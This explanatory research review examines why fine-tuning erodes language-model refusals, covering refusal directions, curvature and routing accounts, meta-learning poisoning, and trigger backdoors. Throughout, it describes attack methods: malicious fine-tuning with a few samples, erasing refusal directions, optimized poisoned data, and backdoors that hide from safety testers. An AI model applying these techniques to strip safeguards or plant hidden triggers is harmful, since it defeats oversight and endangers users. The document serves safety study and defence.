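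Shallow safety training can't be the whole explanation, though. Qi, Panda and colleagues also trained Llama-2 on 256 samples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer already under way. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time before this training and 2.8% afterwards. But malicious fine-tuning still broke the retrained model's safeguards, if less thoroughly in several cases. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that safety training in stages can also affect later parts of an answer. It suppressed the text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did.

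### One direction for refusal

Refusal also looks simple inside the network. As a model processes text, each layer produces activations, a list of thousands of numbers that represents a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular combination of the numbers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights and found a single direction in each that controlled refusal. Erasing it from the activations stopped the model from refusing most harmful requests, while adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma-7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

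Later work found more than one direction for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests with missing information and of tasks the model can't do. Each had its own direction, typically 53 to 66 degrees away from the others. Yet pushing the activations along any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, for example whether it cited a policy or asked for clarification. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found whole families of directions that can control refusal.

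For malicious fine-tuning, the number of directions that control refusal matters less than the fact that different kinds of harmful requests share one. Joad and colleagues found that erasing the direction for safety refusals also made refusals of hate speech and help with crime collapse, while 30% to 50% of refusals remained for requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Because these experiments changed activations directly, they show that a small change is enough to stop refusals, but not that fine-tuning on ten harmful samples produces the same change.

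### How one sample affects other requests

A toy example shows why a shared control would make a few samples go a long way. Suppose that a model refuses a request with probability

$$\sigma(w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w}}$$

where $w$ is the weight on a feature that all harmful requests have in common. Start at $w = 4$, and train the model to comply with one harmful request. The quantity to minimize is $-\log(1 - \sigma(w))$, whose slope is $\sigma(w)$. With a learning rate (the multiplier that sets the size of each step) of 1, every step therefore lowers $w$ by the current probability of refusal.

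| Steps | Weight $w$ | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 98% |
| 1 | 3.02 | 95% |
| 2 | 2.06 | 89% |
| 3 | 1.18 | 76% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 60% |
| 5 | −0.19 | 45% |

The attacker has used one sample, but the probability of refusal falls to 45% for every request with the feature. If each request had its own weight, only the trained request would change and the rest would stay at 98%, so the attacker would need a sample for each. The first step moves the weight further than any other but lowers the probability of refusal by only three points, so most of the damage comes in later steps.

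Sharing can also be partial. If the starting value of 4 is the sum of a weight of 2 shared by all requests and a separate weight of 2 for each request, five steps lower refusal of the trained request to 14%, but refusal of the others only to 75%. This example is only an illustration, since a real network has billions of weights and no single tidy feature for harm.

Real models behave as if different kinds of harm share a good deal of structure, as Microsoft's attack with a single request for fake news showed. Orgad and colleagues found shared structure in the weights. When they removed the weights that supported answers about malware, the model also produced far less hate speech and fewer instructions for physical harm. The weights behind different kinds of harm overlapped substantially with each other but hardly at all with those for trivia questions.

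Safety training may create some of this shared structure. When Orgad and colleagues suppressed harmful answers in models without safety training, they did much more damage to other abilities. They also tested one model, OLMo-3-7B, at successive stages of its training, and could reduce harmful answers separately from refusals only after the developers had trained it to prefer good answers over bad ones. These weights help the model write harmful answers and are largely distinct from those that make it refuse, so the result supports the idea of shared features but doesn't identify the one in the toy example.

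Carry-over also has limits. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports how self-interested Qwen3.5-9B's behaviour became as the harmful share of its fine-tuning data varied from 1% to 99%. The model can reason in writing before it answers. With reasoning on, the change stayed within about two percentage points until the harmful share reached 90%, when it rose to about nine. With reasoning off, the same models changed steadily as the harmful share grew. Lower shares had evidently altered the model too, but this did not show in its behaviour while it reasoned. Emergent misalignment also takes more harmful data than removing refusals, and Orgad and colleagues found that it depends on different weights from those behind harmful answers to harmful requests.

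### Why harmless training can curve into harm

None of this explains well why training on mathematics problems or chat summaries should weaken refusals. If safety depends on a few directions among billions of weights, unrelated training should almost always leave the weights nearly unchanged along those directions. A random update to $n$ weights has, on average, a fraction $d/n$ of its squared length within $d$ given directions. With 1,000 sensitive directions in a model of 8 billion weights, that fraction is one in 8 million.

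Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training can begin at right angles to the sensitive directions and then curve into them. Let $g(\theta)$ be the slope of the fine-tuning loss at weights $\theta$, and let training follow that slope downhill from the starting weights $\theta^*$. After an amount of training $t$, the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g(\theta^*) + \frac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g(\theta^*)\,g(\theta^*) + \ldots$$

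The first term is the initial direction of training. The second describes how the gradient changes direction as the weights move, and it can point in the sensitive directions even when the first term does not.

This can happen with just two weights. Let $x$ serve the new task and $y$ control safety, with both starting at zero, and let the fine-tuning loss be $-x - kxy$. At the start, the slope in the $y$ direction is zero, so training moves only $x$. After training for time $t$, $x$ has grown to about $t$. Increasing $y$ now also lowers the loss, so $y$ moves at a speed of about $kt$ and has reached about $kt^2/2$. If the harm to safety is $\frac{1}{2}\lambda y^2$, where $\lambda$ measures how sensitive safety is to $y$, the harm is about $\lambda k^2 t^4/8$.

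Springer and colleagues prove a general version. Under their conditions, the loss of safety early in training grows at least in proportion to $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$, where $\gamma$ measures how strongly the path bends into the sensitive directions and $t$ is the amount of training. Doubling the amount of training multiplies this lower bound by 16. A model could therefore look unaffected for a while and then fail quickly, even though the loss of safety grows smoothly.

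The law assumes that safety depends on a small number of directions, that training starts nearly at right angles to them, and that the path bends towards them. The proof also treats training as continuous and smooth, and holds only near the starting weights. For simplicity, it assumes that the original model is already optimal in every safety-related skill, although the researchers say that weaker conditions would do. The damage they call "structurally inevitable" is inevitable only where these conditions hold.

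Malicious samples usually break the second condition. Training a model to comply with harmful requests directly weakens its refusals, so movement in the sensitive directions grows in proportion to $t$ and the harm in proportion to $t^2$. Springer and colleagues treat this as a separate and simpler case. Their fourth-power law explains accidental damage, not an attack with ten harmful samples. For small amounts of training, $t^2$ is much larger than $t^4$, which fits the greater potency of malicious samples.

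The experiments support only part of the theory. Springer and colleagues confirmed that safety is sensitive to relatively few directions in the weights. They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and scored how far each finished update lay in those directions. The score mostly separated datasets that damaged safety from those that did less harm when they trained all the weights, but not when they used LoRA. They did not measure the bending because the calculation was too expensive, and a score based on the finished update doesn't show whether the path curved into the sensitive directions or headed there from the start. Their results also include two exceptions to their conclusion that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful. Llama-3.2-3B's harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.11 before training and 1.10 after LoRA training on either chat summaries or mathematics.

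### Recognizing harm without acting on it

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a rival account, in which safety training connects the model's existing recognition of harm to a refusal, and fine-tuning disrupts this connection near the output while the recognition survives. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 ordinary instructions, its rate of harmful answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The rate still reached 52.7% when they picked the 100 samples that conflicted least with safety, so the effect did not require samples that pushed against it. General ability also declined, with accuracy on the MMLU exam falling from 68.6% to 55.0%.

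The researchers then looked at what happened inside a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra safety training. After each layer $\ell$, they read off which first word the model would favour if it had to answer at that point, and calculated

$$m_\ell = \max_{\text{refusal words}} z_\ell - \max_{\text{compliance words}} z_\ell$$

where $z_\ell$ is the model's score for a word. A positive $m_\ell$ means that refusal is ahead. After fine-tuning on harmless samples, the scores for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but those for compliance words rose earlier and ended higher. The refusal signal had lost out without disappearing.

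Guo and colleagues also copied activations from the intact model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the difference in $m$. A high figure is expected there, because the final layer's activations determine the first word almost directly and carry the effects of every earlier layer. Copying earlier layers restored less, which is a more useful finding.

They also point out that broken refusals are easy to repair with a few safety samples. Just making the model start its answer with an apology cut harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version. But an apology worked just as well on the pre-trained Llama-2 and Gemma, which had no safety training to preserve, so this part of the evidence doesn't show that anything from safety training survived.

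*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on malicious fine-tuning. The researchers found that at the end of a user's request, a model's activations group requests by whether they are harmful. A few tokens later, just before the answer, the activations group them by whether the model will refuse. When the researchers asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally did not. After malicious fine-tuning, the models accepted harmful requests, but their internal signal of harmfulness had hardly changed.

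Other studies provide similar evidence. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) traces recognition of harm to early layers and the choice between answering and refusing to a small set of neurons in the final layer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harm in a model's activations become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, even as the model continues writing it. This would explain how a model's safe behaviour can be shallow even though its recognition of harm is not.

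### What would separate the two accounts

The accounts of Springer and Guo could both be right. Springer's describes the path the weights take during training, and Guo's describes what has stopped working by the end. That path could curve into sensitive directions that lie mostly in the final layers. Both predict that samples which don't conflict with safety can still damage it, so Guo and colleagues' result with such samples doesn't favour either account.

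Researchers could test the curvature account by training in very small steps and measuring the probability of refusal after each one. If the account is right, doubling the amount of training early on should multiply the loss of safety by about 16 for harmless data and by about four for malicious data. If the loss grew only fourfold for harmless data too, the updates probably overlapped with the sensitive directions from the start, and curvature would explain little of the loss.

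Where the damage occurs matters more for the routing account. Researchers could freeze the final layers and fine-tune the rest. If refusals collapsed just as fast, changes near the output could not be necessary. They could also copy the final layers' weights from the intact model into the damaged one. Unlike copying activations, this would preserve the effects of the earlier layers, so a return of refusals would be evidence that the fault lay near the output. Guo and colleagues studied only harmless fine-tuning in models with 7 and 8 billion weights, so researchers would need to repeat the same tests with malicious samples and larger models.

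## Does training a model to adapt quickly make it easier to corrupt?

Language models adapt quickly as a by-product of learning to predict text, but meta-learning trains a network specifically for quick adaptation, using many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few samples. A network that can learn a new kind of bird from five photographs might learn something harmful just as fast. Researchers have good evidence that altering a few training images can ruin what a meta-learned network learns from them. They have much less evidence that such a network learns a harmful task faster than an ordinary pre-trained one, and there is some reason to doubt it.

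### Learning in two loops

The best-known method for training a model to adapt quickly is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). MAML finds starting weights from which a model can learn a new task well in a few steps of ordinary training. In their words, it "trains the model to be easy to fine-tune".

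In a typical task, the network is given five labelled images from each of five unfamiliar classes. It trains on these 25 images, called the support set, and then has to classify new images from the same classes.

MAML practises this over and over. It draws a batch of tasks and, for each task $i$, makes a copy of the current starting weights $\theta$ and trains it briefly on the support set. With one step, this inner loop gives

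$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on task $i$ and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. MAML then tests each adapted copy on new images from its task. The outer loop uses the results to improve the starting weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\,\nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i')$$

Here $\beta$ is a second learning rate. The adapted copies are discarded, and only the new starting weights carry over to the next round. After meta-learning, a user with a new task runs only the inner loop.

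Ordinary pre-training reduces the loss at $\theta$, whereas MAML reduces the loss at the adapted parameters $\theta_i'$. Finn and colleagues illustrated the difference with sine waves of varying height and position. Pre-training a network on all the waves at once gave it contradictory outputs for the same input, and it could not fit a new wave from a few points. The MAML network could fit a new wave from five points. Even when all the points lay in one half of the range, it could predict the other half because it had learned that the waves repeat.

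The advantage also appeared with photographs. On MiniImagenet, a standard test with 100 classes of images, MAML reached 63.1% accuracy from five images per class. A network with ordinary pre-training and fine-tuning reached 49.8%, and guessing among the five classes in each task would give 20%.

### A network with two weights

A very small example shows why this might help an attacker. Let a network's output be $g \cdot v \cdot x$, where $x$ is the input, meta-learning sets $g$, and adaptation trains only $v$. Take half the squared error, $\frac{1}{2}(gvx - y)^2$, as the loss for a target $y$. One step then changes $v$ by $\alpha g x\,(y - gvx)$, which moves the output by

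$$\alpha g^2 x^2\,(y - gvx)$$

The bracket is the gap between the target and the current output, so one step closes a fraction $\alpha g^2x^2$ of it. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $x = 1$, each step closes 10% of the remaining gap at $g = 1$ and 90% at $g = 3$. Closing 99% of the original gap therefore takes 44 steps at $g = 1$ and two at $g = 3$. The target affects the size of the gap but not the fraction closed per step, so a large $g$ speeds up training toward a malicious target exactly as much as toward a harmless one.

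Arnold, Iqbal and Sha (2019), in *When MAML Can Adapt Fast and How to Assist When It Cannot*, analysed essentially this model and found that MAML pushes it towards fast adaptation. One of MAML's solutions sets $g$ to $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, or about 3.16 at $\alpha = 0.1$, where a single step closes the entire gap. MAML could not speed up a version with only one weight, because every step closed the same fraction of the gap wherever the weight started. Arnold and colleagues argue that something similar happens in deep networks, where the upper layers control how the lower ones learn.

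However, $g$ and $\alpha$ affect the speed only through the product $\alpha g^2$. An attacker who starts from $g = 1$ can also close 90% of the gap in one step by raising the learning rate to 0.9. Someone who has downloaded the weights can do that, so in this example he gains nothing from meta-learning. A customer of a fine-tuning service that fixes the learning rate would gain more.

The example also has only one thing to learn. Suppose the output has two parts, each with its own $g$, and that all the training tasks vary the first part while the harmful task varies the second. Meta-learning then raises the first $g$ to 3 but leaves the second at 1, so one step closes 90% of the gap on a harmless task and 10% on the harmful one. An attacker's gain therefore depends on how closely the harmful task resembles the meta-training tasks. For example, a network meta-trained to tell animals apart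 may learn to identify protesters no faster than a network without that training.

### Altering a few of the victim's images

An attacker can also exploit quick adaptation without training anything himself. If the victim adapts a network on 25 images from an outside source, whoever supplied one of them controls 4% of the data. In *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2020) tested how much damage such a supplier could do. They assumed that he knew the network completely, and let him make changes too faint for a person to notice without touching the labels. This is MAML's average accuracy on unaltered MiniImagenet pictures after it had adapted to the tampered support set:

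| Images altered, out of 25 | One step of adaptation | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 64.8% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 48.2% | 55.6% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 44.6% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 25.6% | 33.0% | 40.6% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 20.4% | 22.8% |

With ten altered images, the network did about as well as guessing, and no better than one that started from random weights. Random noise of the same strength in ten images lowered its accuracy by only about one percentage point. Xu and colleagues kept only tasks on which the network had originally scored above 55%, so the figures measure the damage to a network that worked before the attack. The attack was less effective on handwritten characters, where accuracy after one step fell from 99.0% to 96.2% with one altered image and to 77.8% with five.

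The attacker could also target a single class. Altering all five of its images cut the network's accuracy on that class to around 10%. Altering images from a different class could lower it too, so that tampering with the dogs made the network worse at recognizing cats. This worked best when the network took only one step.

Comparing results across the columns gives the most direct evidence about speed. With five altered images, the network lost 38 points of accuracy after one step but 26 after ten. A network that does all its learning in one large step may well be more fragile. But the ten-step attack may have been weaker, because an attacker has to calculate the changes through every step of the adaptation, which gets harder with more steps. On the handwritten characters, extra steps made little difference to the accuracy lost from five altered images.

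In *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022) tested whether an attacker needs images designed specifically for poisoning. They attacked Simple CNAPs, a meta-learner in which a second network adjusts the classifier based on the support set. They designed some images to work together to mislead this adjustment. For comparison, they also inserted ordinary adversarial images into the support set, each altered only so that a finished classifier would mislabel it.

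When the attacker knew the network, the purpose-built images did far more damage than ordinary adversarial images. Oldewage and colleagues altered a fifth of the support images, and accuracy on photographs from ImageNet fell from 52.2% to 14.8% with the purpose-built images but only to 42.8% with the ordinary ones. For pictures of aircraft, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 7.2% with the purpose-built images and to 65.3% with the ordinary ones. The purpose-built images did more damage in all ten collections they tested.

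The surprising result in the title appears when the attacker prepares the images on one network and the victim uses another. In the following test, the attacker tampered with half of a support set of small colour photographs.

| Victim's network | No attack | Purpose-built images | Ordinary adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one the attacker used | 54.5% | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| The same one without its adaptive layers | 50.5% | 32.7% | 28.2% |
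| A separately trained one of similar design | 40.1% | 28.9% | 29.9% |

The purpose-built images lost most of their effect against the other two networks and did about as well as the ordinary ones. Oldewage and colleagues tried several ways to fix this, but none made the purpose-built images significantly better than the ordinary ones. An outsider who contributes samples seldom knows which network will learn from them, so the last two rows are closer to his situation. The first row applies if he guesses the network correctly, which is easier when many people build on the same public network.

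Neither study shows that meta-learning is to blame, because neither ran the same attack on an ordinary pre-trained network. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) report figures for both kinds of network in *On Fast Adversarial Robustness Adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, but for altered test images instead of altered training images. Both had almost no resistance to this attack, with accuracy of 3.2% for MAML and 3.5% for a network with ordinary supervised training.

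### Backdoors in a tiny dataset

Poisoning a small support set has drawbacks for the attacker too. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*, tried to plant backdoors in image classifiers through the support set, so that the classifiers would assign any picture with a certain patch to the attacker's chosen class. They assumed the victim had a clean pre-trained network and took only the support images from an untrustworthy source.

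The standard attack methods, designed for large datasets, mostly worked badly. With so few images, the network tended either to ignore the trigger or to learn it at the expense of its real task. The victim could also look through all 25 images. Poisoning just one image per class alters a fifth of the set, and a wolf labeled "bowl" is easy to spot in a class of five images.

Two of the standard methods still succeeded in most attempts. One succeeded 69.8% of the time on an ordinary pre-trained network, with accuracy on clean images as high as with the attack that Liu and colleagues later designed, but it relied on wrong labels. The other succeeded 77.1% of the time against MAML. It used correct labels but put a visible pattern in the pictures.

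The redesigned attack fitted the trigger to the victim's network and made faint changes to every image in the support set, leaving the labels correct. It succeeded 89.1% of the time on the ordinary pre-trained network, 81.2% on MAML, and 60.1% on a third type of network, which compares new images with the support set without training on it. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2 to 8 points. The backdoor still worked more than three-quarters of the time after ten rounds of further training on clean images.

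Even with one image per class, the success rate was 77.1%. But those few images make up the whole dataset, and the attacker also has to know the network. When Liu and colleagues prepared the images on one network and used them on another, the success rate fell to around 20%, which is chance level for five classes. Preparing the images on several networks combined raised it to just over 40%.

### Would a harmful task be faster to learn?

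The experiments above concern victims who adapt a network on tampered data. An attacker who trains the network himself would want to know whether starting from a meta-learned network saves samples or gradient steps. Finn and colleagues provide the best evidence that it might. Their MAML networks learned new tasks faster than ordinary pre-trained ones, even when the learning rate had been tuned for the pre-trained networks. An attacker therefore could not get the same advantage just by changing $\alpha$. In one set of tests, simulated robots had to learn to run in a new direction or at a new speed, and MAML needed only two or three gradient steps to do well. Ordinary pre-training was sometimes worse than starting from random weights.

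All of those tasks were harmless. To test the claim about attackers, researchers would need two networks of the same design, one with ordinary pre-training and one with meta-learning on the same data. They would find the best learning rate for each, train both on the same harmful samples, and count the steps each took to learn the harmful task. They would then repeat the test with a harmless task of similar difficulty, to see whether any advantage was specific to harmful tasks. Neither Finn and colleagues nor Xu, Oldewage, Liu and their colleagues ran this comparison.

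Liu and colleagues came closest to testing this, since a backdoor is malicious behavior that a network learns, and they tried eight attacks on both kinds of network. Four succeeded more often against MAML and four against the ordinary pre-trained network, and the average success rates were 52% against MAML and 48% against the ordinary network. This is no evidence that meta-learning made backdoors easier to plant, because the difference is small and the results varied so much between attacks. The two networks also adapted in different ways, as the ordinary one trained only a final layer on the support set.

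*Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019), by Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, gives a reason to expect that training a model to adapt quickly makes little difference to how easily it can be corrupted. They tested whether MAML finds weights that are ready to change a lot, or features so useful that they hardly need to change. When they froze every layer except the last in a MAML-trained network while it adapted to new tasks, accuracy fell only from 63.1% to 61.0% with five images per class, and from 46.9% to 46.3% with one.

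Raghu and colleagues also compared each layer's activations before and after ordinary adaptation, on a scale where 1 means identical. The lower layers scored above 0.9, and the last layer scored below 0.5. The last layer has to change because the output that meant "dog" in one task may mean "airplane" in the next. They then removed the inner loop from the lower layers during meta-training as well. The simplified method did about as well as MAML on pictures, handwritten characters and simulated robots.

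If quick adaptation comes mostly from good features, meta-learning gives an attacker little that ordinary pre-training on enough data could not. The two-weight network is consistent with this view. Its $g$ stays fixed during adaptation, so it acts as a feature, and a larger $g$ is a stronger feature. Any training that produces strong features for a task will make that task fast to learn, even if the trainer wasn't aiming for speed.

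Another result from Liu and colleagues supports this. They tried their redesigned backdoor on four versions of CLIP, an OpenAI network pre-trained on a very large set of pictures and captions without MAML's loops. The attack succeeded between 81.8% and 99.9% of the time, and on three of the versions it succeeded more often than on either of their smaller networks. They suggest that CLIP separates different kinds of image so well that it can easily separate a trigger from all of them too. This evidence suggests that a network's vulnerability to backdoors depends more on the quality of its features than on the method that produced them.

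### Protecting the support set

The two loops can serve a defender as well. Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, changed what the outer loop tests. The network adapts to clean images as usual, but the outer loop then measures its loss on images altered to fool it:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L_i(\theta_i';\ x + \delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to a test image $x$, and $\epsilon$ limits its size. The best starting weights are those from which ordinary adaptation produces a robust classifier. Goldblum and colleagues report that this classifier withstood altered images far better than a robust network adapted by transfer learning.

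The protection costs accuracy. Wang and colleagues compared the methods on MiniImagenet tasks with one image per class.

| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MAML | 43.6% | 3.2% |
| Goldblum and colleagues | 29.6% | 24.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, cheaper version | 40.8% | 23.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, most robust version | 38.6% | 26.8% |

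The versions by Wang and colleagues lose less accuracy because they keep some weight on clean images in the outer loop. Wang and colleagues also found that the user doesn't need robust training when adapting the network, since it raised accuracy on altered images only from 22.9% to 23.5%.

These defenses protect against altered test images, but a network that classifies those images correctly could still learn the wrong thing from a poisoned support set. The same approach could in theory cover poisoning if the inner loop adapted to tampered samples and the outer loop penalized the damage. Developers have used related two-loop training to make models resist malicious fine-tuning, and attackers have used it to prepare models that turn harmful when someone else fine-tunes them.

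Checking the support set is a more direct defence. *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (Tan, Chong and colleagues, 2021) relies on the similarity between poisoned images. When an attacker alters all five images of a class, the alterations tend to resemble each other, so the network finds the images more alike than it would find five clean ones. When one network used some images of a class to identify the others, it was correct every time for poisoned images and 78% of the time for clean ones.

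Their detector sets one of the five images aside, passes the other four through a filter that removes fine detail, and measures how much this changes the network's prediction for the fifth. A large change suggests that the images shared something besides their subject. With the best filter and all five images altered, the detector scored a poisoned set higher than a clean one between 94% and 99.9% of the time (guessing would give 50%), depending on the network, the pictures and the attack.

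The detector did less well when only one image was altered, partly because that image might be the one set aside, though a single altered image also did less harm. The attackers in these tests did not try to evade the detector, and some of the simpler filters were unreliable, so the best figures probably overstate how well the defence would work against an attacker who knows about it.

*FCert* (2024) guarantees that its classifier will give a test input the same label as it would have without poisoning, as long as the number of poisoned support samples stays below a certain bound. The guarantee doesn't rely on detecting those samples, and it covers any kind of tampering, including methods not yet invented. It can't cover an attacker who changes the entire support set, as Liu and colleagues did, because a classifier whose labels stayed the same however its samples changed could not learn from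 them.

These defences help people who adapt a network on data they don't fully trust. They do nothing against an attacker who has the weights and chooses the samples, since he can fine-tune the network without the defences.

### Large language models as few-shot learners

Ordinary pre-training of a language model has no outer loop that measures how well the model does after fine-tuning, so the argument that MAML trains a network to be sensitive to new tasks doesn't directly apply. The argument about feature reuse does apply, because pre-training has already supplied most of what a harmful answer needs. Even without training for fast adaptation, the model behaves as if its refusals had a large $g$ in the two-weight network, so a small change to the weights produces a large change in its answers.

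The evidence doesn't clearly show whether models that learn faster are also easier to corrupt. Ten harmful samples did more damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo than to the smaller Llama-2-7b-Chat, which fits the idea. But the two models also differed in their safety training and in how they were fine-tuned, and either difference could explain the gap. Yang and colleagues almost completely corrupted all eight models they attacked, so their results don't show which models were easier to corrupt.

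A fairer comparison would use saved copies of one model from different stages of its pre-training. Researchers could give each copy the same safety training, then measure how many samples it needs to learn a harmless task and how many it needs to lose its refusals. If both numbers fell as pre-training went on, the ability to adapt would itself be a risk. If the number needed to remove refusals stayed the same at every stage, shallow safety training would be the better explanation.

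Language models can also learn from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. SNAIL, one of the meta-learners that Xu and colleagues attacked, works similarly. It reads a series of labelled images and then predicts the label of the next one. Its accuracy on handwritten characters dropped sharply as they altered more of the images, and tampering with one class also damaged its predictions for another. A language model might be vulnerable to the same attack if an attacker supplied some of the examples in its prompt, but SNAIL is a far smaller network, so its results are weak evidence of how much tampering a large model would tolerate. A new prompt with clean examples would undo the damage, because the weights would not have changed.

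*FCert*'s guarantee extends to text, and its tests included models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. The guarantee applies to classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. A chatbot has no such list, so proving that its output stays the same would be much harder. The proof would also be less useful, because two answers with different wording can be equally harmful.

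## Can an attacker succeed without running the fine-tuning?

An attacker can corrupt a model without running the fine-tuning, either by adding malicious samples to a victim's training data or by giving the victim a model that has already been tampered with. Researchers have made both attacks work on language models. Poisoning the data takes surprisingly few samples, but further training on clean data often weakens or removes the effects. A tampered model can pass safety tests and become harmful only after the victim fine-tunes it on harmless data. Researchers have shown this only in small models, and whether it works depends heavily on how the victim trains.

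### Poisoning and backdoors

Since a victim would probably discard a model that had got worse overall, most research on poisoning concerns narrower goals. One is to make the model fail on a single input the attacker cares about. Another is to plant a backdoor, which requires samples that pair a trigger with the unwanted behaviour. The victim's own clean samples help to hide the backdoor, because training on them keeps the model's behaviour normal when the trigger is absent.

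Researchers therefore have to measure a backdoor with at least two rates, one with the trigger and one without. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) also measured a third, with phrases that resemble the trigger. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned, to make it comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. One such model complied with 96% of harmful requests when the phrase was there and with none when it wasn't, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have seen it refuse every harmful request. When a similar phrase replaced the trigger, the model behaved normally 93% of the time.

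### From one altered image to nested optimization

Early work on poisoning pre-trained networks dealt with images. In *Poison Frogs!* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues showed that one altered image could be enough to make a classifier mislabel a chosen picture when the victim used transfer learning. Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to mistake a particular photograph of a fish for a dog. He changes a photograph of a dog very slightly, so that it still looks like the same dog to a person, but the pre-trained network gives it almost the same features as the fish. The person labeling the data gives it the correct label, "dog". The victim then trains only a final layer, which takes the features as its input, and that layer learns to label them "dog". The fish photograph has nearly the same features, so it gets the same label.

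The attack needs no wrong label and no trigger, and it hardly changes the classifier's accuracy on other pictures, but it relies on the features staying fixed. If the victim trains every layer, the network can learn to separate the dog and the fish again, and in that case Shafahi and colleagues needed around 50 altered images.

*MetaPoison* (2020), by Huang, Geiping and colleagues, replaced this trick with a general method. It treats the choice of poisoned samples as one optimization problem wrapped around another:

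$$\min_{P}\ L_{\text{attack}}\big(\theta^*(P)\big), \qquad \theta^*(P) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ L_{\text{train}}(\theta;\ C \cup P)$$

Here $C$ is the victim's clean data, $P$ the poisoned samples and $\theta^*(P)$ the weights the victim gets by training on both. The inner problem is the victim's training. The outer problem is to adjust the poisoned samples so that this training produces the mistake the attacker wants. Solving the outer problem exactly would mean training a network from scratch for every small adjustment, so Huang and colleagues looked only a few training steps ahead, using networks at several stages of training. Their samples also worked on Google's commercial image-classification service, whose training method they could not see.

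This has the same two-loop structure as MAML, except that the outer loop changes the data and leaves the starting weights alone.

### Does a larger dataset protect the victim?

For years, researchers described poisoning by the share of the training data that an attacker controls. If an attack requires a fixed share, larger datasets are harder to poison. A model with 13 billion weights typically trains on about 260 billion tokens. To supply 0.1% of them, a share assumed in earlier studies, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

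Souly and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned documents in the training data or on their number. They pre-trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount of data, and ran every configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

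The backdoor did not take hold in any size of model with 100 documents, but it worked in all of them with 250. Souly and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted a rise of 50 as a success, and the trigger raised it by more than 200. The 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens for the largest model, or 0.00016% of its training data, and to 0.0035% for the smallest. The results were nearly the same across model sizes, even though this share differed by a factor of about 20.

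A likely reason is that the trigger appears only in the poisoned documents, so adding clean documents gives the model no examples of the trigger followed by sensible text. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution. In another experiment on the 6.9-billion-weight model Pythia, they found that the attack needed more poisoned samples when many of them fell into the same batch. They suspect that the model has to take a certain number of steps on poisoned data, and that samples in the same batch share a step.

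The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues mixed poisoned samples into datasets of between 1,000 and 100,000 samples and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them for one pass. They then searched for a simple formula for the success rate $S$, given $\beta$ poisoned samples in a dataset of $n$:

$$S \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

As $\beta$ grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and $S$ rises towards its ceiling of 86%. According to the formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned samples for $S$ to reach 80% when $n$ is 1,000, and about 34 when $n$ is 100,000, which is about four more samples for a hundred times as much data. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have led to a different formula, so it should not be trusted far outside the range they tested.

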